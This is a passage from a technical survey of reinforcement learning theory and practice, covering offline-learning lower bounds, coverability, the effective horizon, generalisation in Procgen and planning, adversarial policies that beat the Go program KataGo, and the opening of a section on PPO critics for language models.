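| Chance of Z from a sealed room | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Better action in the lobby | 1 | 2 |

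The dataset contains steps from all rooms, open and sealed, in equal proportions, but no steps that start in Z. In both buildings, an eighth of the steps from rooms lead to X, three eighths to Z and half to Y, so the learner cannot use these frequencies to tell the buildings apart. Steps from the lobby identify a few open rooms, but the learner also needs steps that start in those same rooms. The dataset rarely contains both when there are far more rooms than recorded steps.

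This problem comfortably meets the usual conditions. C is at most 16 and there are two actions. Foster and colleagues chose the reward at Z so that every room in a building has the same value, 1/4 in A and 1/2 in B. F therefore needs only two functions, one of which is exactly right. Even so, they proved that any algorithm needs on the order of S^(1/3) samples, where S is the number of states. With fewer, it does badly in at least one of the buildings.

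The cube root grows slowly, so a thousand times as many states require only ten times as much data. But if each state is an image of 10 by 10 black or white pixels, there are about 10³⁰ states, and the cube root is about 10¹⁰.

The surprising cause is over-coverage, where the data include states that no policy can reach. Without the records from sealed rooms, every step from a room would start in an open one, and the learner could tell a 1/4 chance of X from a 1/2 chance with a few dozen records. An agent that could act in the building would also need only a few dozen tries of action 2. C does not reflect the problem, because it rises when the data have too little of what a policy visits but takes no account of irrelevant extra data. A researcher could produce such data by starting a simulated robot in random poses, if the robot could never get into some of them by itself.

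Completeness would rule out this example. Suppose we apply one Bellman update in building B to the Q-function for building A. The update gives open rooms a value of 1/2 and sealed rooms a value of 1/6. To be complete, F would need a separate function for every possible set of open rooms, and the number of such sets grows exponentially with the number of rooms.

Foster and colleagues also proved a version in which the data contain only states that some policy reaches. It uses many layers of rooms instead of a single set of sealed rooms, and the chance of reaching Z roughly halves with each layer. The required number of samples then grows either with the number of states, or exponentially with C or 1/(1 − γ). Both proofs rely on random transitions. In deterministic environments, choosing the function that best satisfies the Bellman equation works with only realizability and good coverage. These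 lower bounds therefore don't apply to a deterministic robot simulator, although C may still be enormous.

### Linear features

Suppose the Q-function is a weighted sum of d known features of each state-action pair. In ordinary regression, data that vary in every direction of the feature space are enough to determine all d weights, even if the data leave out most inputs.

In reinforcement learning, data that cover the feature space may not be enough to determine the values. In the earlier two-state example, suppose γ is 0.5 and every step in state 2 earns an unknown reward r. The true values are r and 2r, which the form (w, 2w) represents exactly when w = r. There is only one feature, so data from state 1 alone cover the whole feature space. But the Bellman equation for the recorded step is w = 0.5 × 2w, which holds for every w, so no amount of data from state 1 can determine w.

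Philip Amortila and colleagues proved in 2020 that this kind of failure can occur with only two states. Other researchers have constructed linear problems in which the required data grow exponentially with the horizon or with d, but the data in those problems miss states that matter, so poor coverage could explain the failure. Poor coverage doesn't explain it in the building. If the two candidate Q-functions serve as the features, the problem is linear with d = 2, C is at most 16, and the lower bound still applies.

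### Whole runs instead of single steps

The building problem is hard partly because the dataset consists of separate steps, not complete runs. A complete run that starts with action 2 passes through an open room and ends in X or Y, so a few dozen such runs would be enough to solve the problem. Robots and hospitals usually record complete runs, but Foster and colleagues left open whether having complete runs would remove the barrier in general.

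Jia and colleagues found that they do not, at least for estimating the value of a given policy. In their problems, F contains two functions, one of which is the policy's true Q-function. C grows only as the cube of the horizon H, but the required number of runs grows exponentially with H.

The difficulty comes from states that have the same value under every function in F but lead to different next states. Suppose the target policy moves from A to B, then from B to C, where it stays. If every function in F gives A and B the same value, and each state appears in the real problem as a huge number of different observations, the learner cannot tell A and B apart, and the best it can do is merge them.

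Most of the records from the merged state come from A, where the target policy's action leads to B, so the policy appears to stay in the merged state. With a horizon of 50, the target policy has at least a 2.5% chance of still being there at the end in the merged model, although it actually leaves after two steps. The policy that gathered the data leaves the merged state about half the time at each step, so almost none of the late records come from there, and the ratio that defines C is at least about 3 × 10¹³ in the merged model. Jia and colleagues proved that this ratio, which they call aggregated concentrability, determines how much data the learner needs in the worst case.

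A complete run would reveal the secret by showing the sequence A, B, C. Jia and colleagues therefore inserted extra waiting steps. At each one, the policy that gathers the data has a 50% chance of triggering a replacement, in which the environment swaps the current state for a random one from the same stage. After 20 waiting steps, the chance that no replacement has happened is about one in a million. Once a replacement happens, the later part of the run has no connection to the earlier part, so the run is no more useful than separate steps. The target policy never triggers a replacement, so its value stays the same.

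*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) also assumes complete runs and a finite C, but requires the Q-function of every policy that depends only on the current state to be linear in d known features. It proves that an algorithm can then find a policy within ε of the best from about C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² runs, regardless of the number of states.

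The proof separates states where the choice of action matters from states where it makes almost no difference. If the learner skips the second kind, the remaining problem has a much simpler linear structure, in which the Bellman update of any function is also linear. To skip a state, the learner has to add up the rewards until the next state where the choice matters, which requires data from complete runs rather than separate steps.

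The two results do not conflict, because Jia and colleagues required F to represent only the policy under evaluation. A linear form that holds for every policy is a much stronger restriction on the environment. With C finite in every case, the results fit together like this:

| Data | What F can represent | Is a polynomial amount of data enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | The Bellman update of each of its functions | Yes, with fitted Q-iteration |
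| Separate steps | Every policy's Q-function | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| Complete runs | Only the target policy's Q-function | No (Jia and colleagues) |
| Complete runs | Every policy's Q-function, in linear form | Yes (Tkachuk and colleagues) |

A polynomial amount of data can still be impossible to collect. If C is 16, H and d are both 10, and the allowed loss is 1 out of a possible return of 10, the formula gives about 6.6 × 10¹⁵ runs, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tkachuk and colleagues also left open whether any algorithm can do the computation in a reasonable time. Nobody can check from a dataset whether the Q-functions of all policies are linear in the chosen features.

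### Covering one good policy

C requires the data to cover every policy, including bad ones. An ordinary learner needs this because it may choose any policy whose value it overestimates. A pessimistic learner, such as conservative Q-learning, is designed to avoid that mistake, so it can work with less coverage.

Suppose the learner calculates a lower bound L on each policy's true value V, and picks the policy with the highest L. Compare its choice with some good policy that the data cover well:

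V(chosen) ≥ L(chosen) ≥ L(good) = V(good) − gap

The gap is the good policy's true value minus its lower bound. It is small if the data cover the good policy. Poor coverage of other policies does no harm, because it only lowers their bounds.

The matching measure, single-policy concentrability, uses the same ratio as C but only for one policy, usually the best one. In the tree with 10¹² leaves, recordings of an expert who always takes the best path have a single-policy coefficient of 1. If the expert took a random path in 99% of runs, the coefficient would be about 100, which is still manageable.

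The argument relies on correct lower bounds. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Conservative Offline RL with General Function Approximation via Augmented Lagrangian*, note that such bounds are hard to obtain for neural networks and that researchers have found the existing heuristics unreliable. Their method avoids these bounds. It learns the ratio ν/μ for each state-action pair and uses it as a weight to turn the recorded distribution into that of a new policy. The weights have a fixed upper limit, which keeps the new policy near the data. With N recorded steps, the new policy's shortfall against the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as much data. An earlier analysis of a similar method had proved a rate of only 1/N^(1/6), at which halving the shortfall takes 64 times as much data.

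These weights would also solve the building problem, since sealed rooms should have a weight of 0. But the learner must pick them from a set of candidates that includes the right pattern of open and sealed rooms. Unless the designer already knows a lot about the building, the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the number of rooms. Foster and colleagues use their example to argue that such a set can be too large to be useful. So pessimism reduces the need for coverage, but the learner still needs a suitable set of functions.

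### When the agent gathers its own data

An agent that can act does not depend on somebody else's dataset, but it still has to visit enough of the environment. Xie and colleagues asked how well the best possible dataset could cover it. They call the answer coverability: the lowest C that any distribution of data could achieve, even if someone who knew the environment perfectly had designed it. They proved that coverability also has a second form:

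coverability = Σ (highest probability with which any policy reaches (s, a))

The sum is over all state-action pairs at a given step, and coverability is its largest value over the steps. Coverability is small when all policies reach much the same states. In the tree, for each leaf, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the sum is at least 10¹².

Xie and colleagues proved that low coverability is enough for efficient learning if F is complete, even though the agent does not know what the ideal distribution is. Their analysis concerns an existing algorithm called GOLF. It keeps every candidate Q-function that fits the data so far and follows the one that predicts the highest return. If the prediction was right, the agent has done well. If it was wrong, the new run is evidence against that function. Coverability limits how often a run can lead somewhere that the earlier data barely include.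 Apart from logarithmic factors, the average shortfall after T runs is at most about

H · √(coverability · log|F| / T)

so the number of runs needed grows in direct proportion to coverability.

Coverability depends on how many different situations the agent's own choices can bring about, not on the dimension of its observations. If an Atari game has a small number of internal states, showing them as images of thousands of pixels leaves coverability unchanged. Things that the agent cannot affect, such as passing clouds in a camera image, don't raise it either. The eight cubes are hard in this sense because the robot can put them in about 10¹⁶ arrangements, and they would be just as hard if the agent received 16 coordinates instead of an image. However, the guarantee also assumes completeness, and Xie and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to construct a complete F for such image-based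 problems in general.

Data that covers a single good policy is enough for a pessimistic offline learner, but this doesn't help an agent that starts without data. In every environment, the best policy's own distribution covers that policy perfectly, but the agent doesn't know that distribution. If only one leaf in the tree holds a reward, a few recordings of an expert can replace a search through 10¹² leaves.

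### Why deep reinforcement learning often works anyway

All these lower bounds concern the hardest problem that fits a set of assumptions. They do not show how hard a typical problem is, and deep reinforcement learning often succeeds on problems where the bounds allow failure. Another important limitation is that the definitions of C and coverability do not include rewards.

Suppose that one of the four actions at each step in the tree now earns a point, replacing the single rewarding leaf, and the agent receives its total at the end. The tree has the same 10¹² leaves and the same coverage, but the best path is now easy to find. An agent that makes the right first move and then acts at random earns 5.75 points on average, against 4.75 after a wrong first move. About 100 random runs for each action are enough to detect this difference. The agent can then fix its first move and test the second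 in the same way. After 8,000 runs it has very probably found the best path.

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) turned this procedure into an algorithm called GORP and asked how often it would work. They assembled 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles, with horizons of 10 to 200 steps. For each environment, they listed every state, in some cases more than 100 million, to calculate exact Q-values.

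In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy. After five million steps, PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, had found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Some of the others require looking a few moves ahead. GORP then tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with m random runs, and takes the first action of the best sequence. With A actions per step, the effective horizon is the smallest value of

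k + log_A(m)

for which the algorithm finds the best policy at least half the time. In the tree with points, k is 1 and m is about 100, so the effective horizon is about 4. In the tree with one rewarding leaf, it is close to the full 20, because almost no random run finds the reward.

For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions, the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵ steps of experience. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million. PPO and DQN each needed less than 1.5 million. Across all the environments, Laidlaw and colleagues compared several predictions of how much experience PPO would need, using the environments that it solved:

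| Prediction from | Rank correlation with PPO's need | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound | 0.24 | 7 × 10¹⁰ |
| Time to visit every state-action pair at random | 0.35 | 6 million |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 |
| DQN's measured need | 0.77 | 2.3 |

The measure in the second row comes closest to testing coverage, and it predicts poorly. PPO solves many environments long before it could have visited everything in them. The effective horizon ranks the environments about as well as another algorithm's results do.

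This analysis covers only deterministic environments, where an agent can memorise a sequence of actions and does not need to generalise. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the same 155 environments random by repeating the previous action 25% of the time. In more than half of them, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-values still achieved at least 95% of the best possible return.

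Their new algorithm, SQIRL, trains a neural network to predict the returns of random runs and then applies at most four rounds of fitted Q-iteration, so it chains together very few bootstrapped estimates. It also gathers new data each time it settles another step of the policy, so in theory the network only has to be accurate on average over the kind of states it was trained on, without having to extrapolate. SQIRL solved 69 of the environments, compared with 76 for DQN and 96 for PPO, and it never succeeded where both others failed. The researchers had to tune it separately for each environment, and they present it as a way to understand deep reinforcement learning rather than as a practical replacement.

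A further explanation comes from models that imitate recorded behaviour and then pick the actions that most often preceded success. If the recorded behaviour was random, such a model chooses its next move as though its later moves will be random, even though it will select those for success too. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) calls this mismatch *incoherence* and argues that deep reinforcement learning approximates policies of this kind. In small test environments, the mismatch was often large when the effective horizon was long.

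These results explain success on benchmarks better than they predict success elsewhere. Calculating the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the environment, which nobody has for a real robot or a hospital. Many of the benchmarks are also games, whose designers usually make sure that a beginner scores some points. GORP and SQIRL also need fresh random runs from each new stage of the policy, which are easy to generate in a simulator. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) counts the reliance on accurate simulators among the main constraints on where reinforcement learning has succeeded. A learner with only a fixed dataset can't make those runs, so it may be unable to solve even a task with a short effective horizon if the data don't cover a good policy.

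## How well do value functions judge states they have never seen?

An agent that learns from camera images almost never receives exactly the same input twice, so its value function has to estimate returns for inputs that are not in the data. The accuracy of those estimates depends on how the network generalises.

### Almost every new input lies outside the data

Interpolation and extrapolation are usually defined by the convex hull of the training data, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A prediction for a point inside the hull is interpolation, and one for a point outside it is extrapolation. The definition is purely geometric, so an extrapolated prediction can still be accurate, even though we might expect a network to do well between its training examples and badly beyond them.

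Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that interpolation almost never happens in data with more than about 100 dimensions. They rely partly on a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988 for points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the convex hull of N earlier points if N is below 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 10¹³ for d = 100. This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains 99.4% of the volume, so almost every point is extreme in some direction. As *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) points out, a model must then extrapolate even if the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

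New images might fall inside the hull of the training images once a trained network has turned both into features. To test this, Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 features at random. The table shows the percentage of test images inside the hull of the training images.

| Features kept | MNIST (handwritten digits) | CIFAR (small photographs) | ImageNet |
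|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 92 | 90 |
| 20 | 52 | 21 | 26 |
| 30 | 14 | 0 | 1 |

Predictions for inputs outside the hull can still be accurate. Suppose the training points lie on a circle, one degree apart. A new point on the circle, halfway between two of them, is outside the hull because the straight line between its neighbours passes just inside the circle. Its value is still easy to estimate if values change smoothly along the circle. Image classifiers are accurate on test images that lie outside the hull, and Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside it is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant yet limited. An engineer therefore can't use the hull to decide which value estimates to trust, since nearly all of them would be for inputs outside it.

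In high dimensions, the training data alone rarely determine the value estimate for an unseen state. Many functions fit the training points equally well but disagree elsewhere, and the network's design and training determine which one it learns. He, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an unusually explicit example in *One for All*. They set a transformer's weights so that each layer performs one round of TD learning on recorded steps supplied as input. A fixed kernel spreads each update to other states. The same weights can estimate values in different robot tasks, provided that the kernel can represent all the value functions involved. He, Dong and colleagues traced failed transfers to a mismatch between the kernel and the new task.

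### Two levels that look alike

The standard test of generalisation in reinforcement learning is Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with automatically generated levels. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 levels of a game and test it on new levels from the same generator. The agent receives a small colour image and chooses among 15 actions. The new levels follow the same rules and differ only in layout, appearance and where objects are placed.

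*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) compares two levels of the game Ninja, in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to its right. Both levels start with the same arrangement of platform and bombs, one on a black background and the other on a blue one. The right action is the same in both, but a trained agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. If γ is 0.99, the first screen is worth 7.9 points in the black level and 6.1 in the blue one.

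This difference isn't visible in the arrangement of objects, so a network can predict both values correctly only by using something peculiar to each level, such as its background. An agent trained on 200 levels predicted a higher value for the shorter one. Its estimates also rose almost in a straight line during a run through a Ninja level, as they would if they were based on the number of steps remaining. An agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern. In a new level, the background gives no information about the length, and even a perfect value function could predict only an average over the levels that begin the same way.

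Memorising such details can also harm the policy, because many agents use one network for both the policy and the value function. Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels of two games. Agents trained on more levels scored higher on new levels, but their value estimates had larger errors during training. Low value error in training was therefore a sign of poor generalisation in these agents, although more levels are also harder for any network to fit.

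The remedy is to train the value function in a separate network and have the policy network predict advantages instead. In the Ninja example, wasting one step loses 0.08 points in the black level and 0.06 in the blue one. These losses differ by only 0.02, while the values differ by 1.8, so learning the backgrounds helps the policy network's predictions much less. A further version also trains the policy's features so that another network can't predict from them which of two screens came earlier in a run.

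With PPO's average score set to 100, this version scored 164 on new levels and 132 on the training levels. PPG, the strongest rival, scored 152 on new levels and 145 on the training levels. The separate value network still appeared to memorise the number of remaining steps. The method keeps this memorisation from affecting the policy, but it does not make the value function any better at judging new levels.

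### Not knowing which level it is

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that better features would not solve the whole problem. It describes a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can read a map that shows exactly where they are, or it can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. After enough practice in the training zoos, it reads all their maps correctly, so using the map is the best policy in every one of them. But if it reads only 80% of unfamiliar maps correctly, it should peek when it enters a new zoo. A Q-function could therefore be exactly right about all the training zoos and still rank the two strategies wrongly in a new one.

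The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know for certain how to read it. Ghosh and colleagues treat this uncertainty as hidden information. They model the problem as a kind of partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't observe the full state. In their version, the epistemic POMDP, each run begins by drawing an environment from those consistent with the training data, in proportion to its probability. The agent then acts without knowing which environment it is in. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this problem equals its expected return in the test. The goal is to find the policy that does best on average across these environments.

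A guessing game shows how much this can matter. The agent sees a picture of a garment and must name it. It loses one point for each wrong guess, and the run ends when it guesses correctly or has made 100 guesses. Suppose that, for one new picture, its training supports an 80% chance that the garment is a shirt and a 20% chance that it is a coat.

| Policy | Return if it is a shirt | Return if it is a coat | Expected return |
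|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 0 | −100 | −20 |
| Guess either with equal probability | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Guess "shirt" two times in three | −0.5 | −2 | −0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0 | −1 | −0.2 |

In training, the agent can learn the right label for every image, and always giving that label is then optimal. Ghosh and colleagues ran DQN on a game of this kind with images of clothing. When its first guess for a new image was wrong, it repeated that guess at every later step because the image, and therefore the Q-values, had not changed. Two variants, one that guessed randomly after a mistake and one that tried the labels in order of confidence, matched DQN in training and did better on new images.

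The best policy uses its memory of earlier guesses. Without memory, the best policy guesses at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is right. For chances of 80% and 20%, it guesses the likelier label twice as often as the other, as in the third row. Many algorithms include a general bonus for random behaviour, but this isn't a reliable substitute, because an agent should act randomly only where it is unsure, and the bonus takes no account of how sure it is.

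To approximate the epistemic POMDP, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels. They penalized each policy for departing too far from a combined policy, which keeps any action to which at least one of the four assigns a high probability. The method outscored PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When they cut the number of training levels in a maze game to 50, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained, random policy. The combined policy avoided this decline. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate all the environments that the data allow.

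Later measurements also show trained policies doing worse than chance. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO on eight Procgen games for eight million steps, a fairly short run. He tested each policy on new levels in two ways, by drawing actions from its probabilities and by always taking the most probable action. He then compared both with an agent that pressed buttons at random. Four of the games show how much the results varied:

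| Game | Random buttons | Actions drawn from the policy | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |

In Miner, the same network performs five times as well as chance or half as well as chance, depending on how the tester picks its actions. An agent that always takes the most probable action may repeat a failing move forever, like the agent that keeps guessing "shirt". Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not isolate the cause. In FruitBot, taking the most probable action worked better, so adding randomness does not always help.

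Generalisation was worse in Heist. Extending training to 25 million steps raised the score on training levels to 6.94, about twice that of random play. The score on new levels stayed at about 3, which is no better than random play.

Exploration may generalize to new levels more easily than goal-seeking because it depends less on knowing where the goal is. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that, in every Procgen game except Ninja, policies trained to explore lost a smaller share of their training performance on new levels than PPO did. But these policies were trained for a different objective, so a smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean a higher game score.

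### Learning from recordings of many levels

PPO can practise on its training levels, whereas offline methods learn only from recordings. In *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024) tested how well offline methods generalise. For each Procgen game, they recorded one million steps by a trained PPO agent on 200 levels, trained several offline methods on the recordings, and tested the resulting agents on 100 new levels. The methods included plain imitation as well as BCQ, CQL and IQL, which all use learned Q-values.

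Imitation did best on both old and new levels, and no offline method matched PPO. Imitation won both when the recordings came from an expert and when half of them came from an earlier version of the agent that scored only half as much. When Mediratta and colleagues trained and tested on a single level with such mixed data, the methods with Q-values matched or beat imitation in most games, but that advantage disappeared when the data came from many levels. On the mixed data, every method's score fell by about the same amount from old to new levels, so the Q-learning methods were already behind on the levels in their data.

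The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. When Mediratta and colleagues kept the total at one million steps but raised the number of levels from 200 to 100,000, performance on new levels improved substantially for the methods they tested. Keeping 200 levels and recording ten times as many steps helped only slightly. In WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent has to find and buy a product that matches a written description, imitation had a similar advantage, with the highest average score on new descriptions. Training the methods for longer improved results on the training descriptions but worsened them on new ones.

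Pessimism may have contributed to the poor results, since lowering the values of unfamiliar actions could also stop an agent from using good actions in a new level. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) argue in *Generalization in offline RL* that its effect depends on whether it treats equivalent situations alike. They used a simulated two-joint arm that has to bring its hand to the centre of a circle. In training, the shoulder is at one of four points on the circle, a quarter turn apart, but in the test it can be anywhere on the circle. Rotating the whole scene doesn't change the torques the arm needs, so the correct values have a rotational symmetry.

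They first trained a network directly on deliberately lowered values. In one set, they lowered the values in the same way at all four positions, and in the other they lowered them differently between positions. The table shows the average return, where 1 is about the best possible.

| Largest reduction | Same at all positions: new positions | Uneven: new positions | Uneven: training positions |
|---|---|---|---|
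| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

A reduction of 10 makes the values useless for predicting the return, but the agent still acts almost perfectly if the reduction is symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues also proved that, for infinitely wide networks, symmetric pessimism can be arbitrarily large without harming generalisation, as long as the best action's value stays sufficiently above the others. The last row of the uneven results is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network in that row was also failing at the training positions.

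In real offline learning, the reductions depend on the dataset, which is rarely symmetric. Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL on recordings from only one of the four positions. With mixed-quality data, the average return at new positions was 0.34. Adding rotated copies of the recordings raised it to 0.68. Training on the original recordings with a penalty whenever the policy's output changed under rotation instead raised it to 0.96. They tested only this arm. They also had to know the symmetry in advance, and nobody can list all the transformations that leave the right action unchanged in a household or a hospital.

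Other recent work on unseen environments is mostly theoretical. *Towards Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang et al., 2024) proposes offline methods that, under its assumptions, provably find near-optimal policies for new environments. According to Weltevrede and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues also argues that pessimism can help generalisation when the agent always starts in the same state and can't observe what differs between environments.

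### Accurate values that don't rank the actions

The arm example shows that badly wrong values can still produce good actions, but accurate values can also produce bad ones. In *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies*, Müller, Oster and colleagues (2026) trained networks on planning problems such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. An exact planner solved small problems, and the networks had to learn from its plans how to solve larger ones. Here a value is the number of steps left in the best plan, so the agent picks the action with the lowest Q-value.

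Some networks learned a value for each state, and others learned a Q-value for each action. Q-value policies are faster because the network processes only the current state, whereas a state-value policy has to process every possible next state. In timing tests, the state-value policies took 4 to 18 times as long. But the Q-networks generalised far worse. With one type of network, the state-value policy could solve Blocksworld problems with up to about 52 blocks, while the Q-value policy managed only about five.

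The Q-networks had fitted their training data well. Their average error for the planner's own actions was between 0.5 and 2.2 steps, depending on the type of network. But their estimates for the other actions differed from their estimates for the planner's actions by less than one step on average. Suppose the planner's plan needs ten more steps from some state. The training data give a cost of 10 for the planner's action and no cost for any other action. A network that outputs 10 for every action fits these data perfectly but gives no basis for choosing between them. In earlier examples, Q-functions overrated actions missing from the data. Here the missing actions merely looked as good as the planner's, which was enough to make the choice almost random. There was no bootstrapping and no noise in the costs, so neither can explain the failure.

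The fix adds a penalty whenever the network's cost for another action is below a bound B:

penalty = the sum of max(0, B − Q(s, a)) over all actions the planner did not take

In the simpler version, B is the planner's remaining cost plus one, so every other action in the example must cost at least 11. This is false when another action is equally good, but the planner's action still ranks first and the policy still follows a best plan. The average gap between the planner's action and the others rose to between 4.7 and 7.7 steps. Errors for the planner's actions fell for two of the three network types.

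With this penalty, the Q-value policies consistently did better than the state-value policies. On difficult problems from a 2023 planning competition, they solved 58% within a minute, compared with 27% for the state-value policies and 55% for LAMA-first, an established planner that doesn't learn. Q-values take less computation, which helps under a time limit, but the Q-value policies also did better in a separate test that limited only the number of actions. The fix requires a planner whose actions are known to be optimal. If the recorded actions were poor, the penalty would train the network to prefer them.

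### Unfamiliar positions in Go

The board game Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, so a program constantly has to judge positions that were not in its training data. KataGo, a leading open-source program, learned by playing against itself. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to choose a move. KataGo plays far better than any human, which would be impossible if its estimates did not generalise well to most new positions.

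*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an exception. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it loses to human amateurs. It wins by creating positions in which a large group of KataGo's stones forms a closed loop. KataGo does not detect the danger to this group until it is too late to save it. Other strong Go programs have the same weakness, and human experts have exploited it without a computer's help.

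More search helped, but the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. The network still judges the positions where the search stops. If the network misjudges all of them in the same way, examining more positions won't correct the error unless the search reaches the capture itself.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. All of them failed against newly trained opponents:

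- KataGo's developer added looped positions to a small share of its training games. The resulting program resisted the original adversary, but a new one won 56% of games against a May 2024 version, even with a large search.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the adversary and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender lost few games to the earlier adversaries. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% of games when the defender used a moderate search.
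- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, in case the original design was to blame. Looped positions defeated that program too.

Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the loop, with a different size or different stones inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human player. The defenders had learned to handle the variants in their training data without learning what those variants have in common. Since changing the network did not help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions that would expose a mistake both sides share.

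These win rates measure the worst case, because the adversaries searched for positions that KataGo misjudges. But rare positions can cause errors without an adversary. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) found badly wrong estimates in a textbook problem where a player sacrifices several stones to capture others. The study suggests the pattern may have been too rare in the network's training data.

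### Is the value function the weak part?

Researchers often blame an inaccurate value function when offline reinforcement learning does worse than imitation. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* by examining how performance changed with the data available for each of three steps: learning the values, turning them into a policy, and applying the policy in states outside the training data.

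The method used to derive a policy from the value function often mattered more than the method used to learn the value function. One common method imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high values. Another follows the value function's gradient toward actions with higher values and penalizes the policy for departing from the recorded actions. Switching from the first to the second often improved results substantially, so the value function must have contained useful information that the first method did not use.

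They also found that policies were often accurate in states like those in the data but went wrong in the new states they reached when run. Murphy cites this study in calling policy generalisation to new states the main bottleneck for current offline methods. Gathering data that covered more states helped, even if the recorded behaviour was worse. Adjusting the policy while it ran, using the value function in the states it met, also helped. This second remedy could work only if the value function was still informative in states where the policy went wrong.

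This seems to conflict with the Ninja result, where the right action carried over to a new level but the value did not. The value of a Ninja screen depends on the length of the level, which the screen doesn't show. In many simulated robot tasks, the state includes the position and speed of every part, so a network has the information needed to estimate the return. A value function may therefore generalise better than the policy in these robot tasks and worse in games like Ninja. On very long tasks, the value function can still be the weak part, because errors accumulate along the chain of estimates.

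## Why do value estimates fail inside long language-model responses?

A language model may write thousands of tokens (words or parts of words) on a mathematics problem before a program checks its answer. In the long robot tasks, value estimates got worse because each one was trained on the next. Developers of language models can avoid this dependence by training the critic directly on the final result of each response, but their critics still often fail to tell good steps from bad ones.

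### Text as a decision problem

The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, which the model picks from a vocabulary of 32,000 to 150,000. Transitions are deterministic, because each action adds one token to the existing text. In mathematics, the reward usually comes only at the end, and is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. With this reward and γ at 1, as is common for language models, the value of a partial response is the probability that the model will go on to finish it correctly. Where no program can check the answer, a learned reward model may supply the score instead.

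Researchers can measure the probability that a partial response will lead to a correct answer. They have the model continue the partial response many times independently and count how many continuations end in a correct answer. This is rarely possible with a physical robot.

For years, the standard training algorithm was PPO, the on-policy method from the comparisons on games. It generates a batch of responses, then makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how far one batch can move a token's probability. The advantages come from a critic, typically a second full-sized language model whose output layer gives one number at each position. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a critic of this size doubles the memory needed for training.

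PPO computes the advantage of token t from the critic's TD errors:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a response has four tokens, the answer is correct, and the critic's values before the four tokens are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8:

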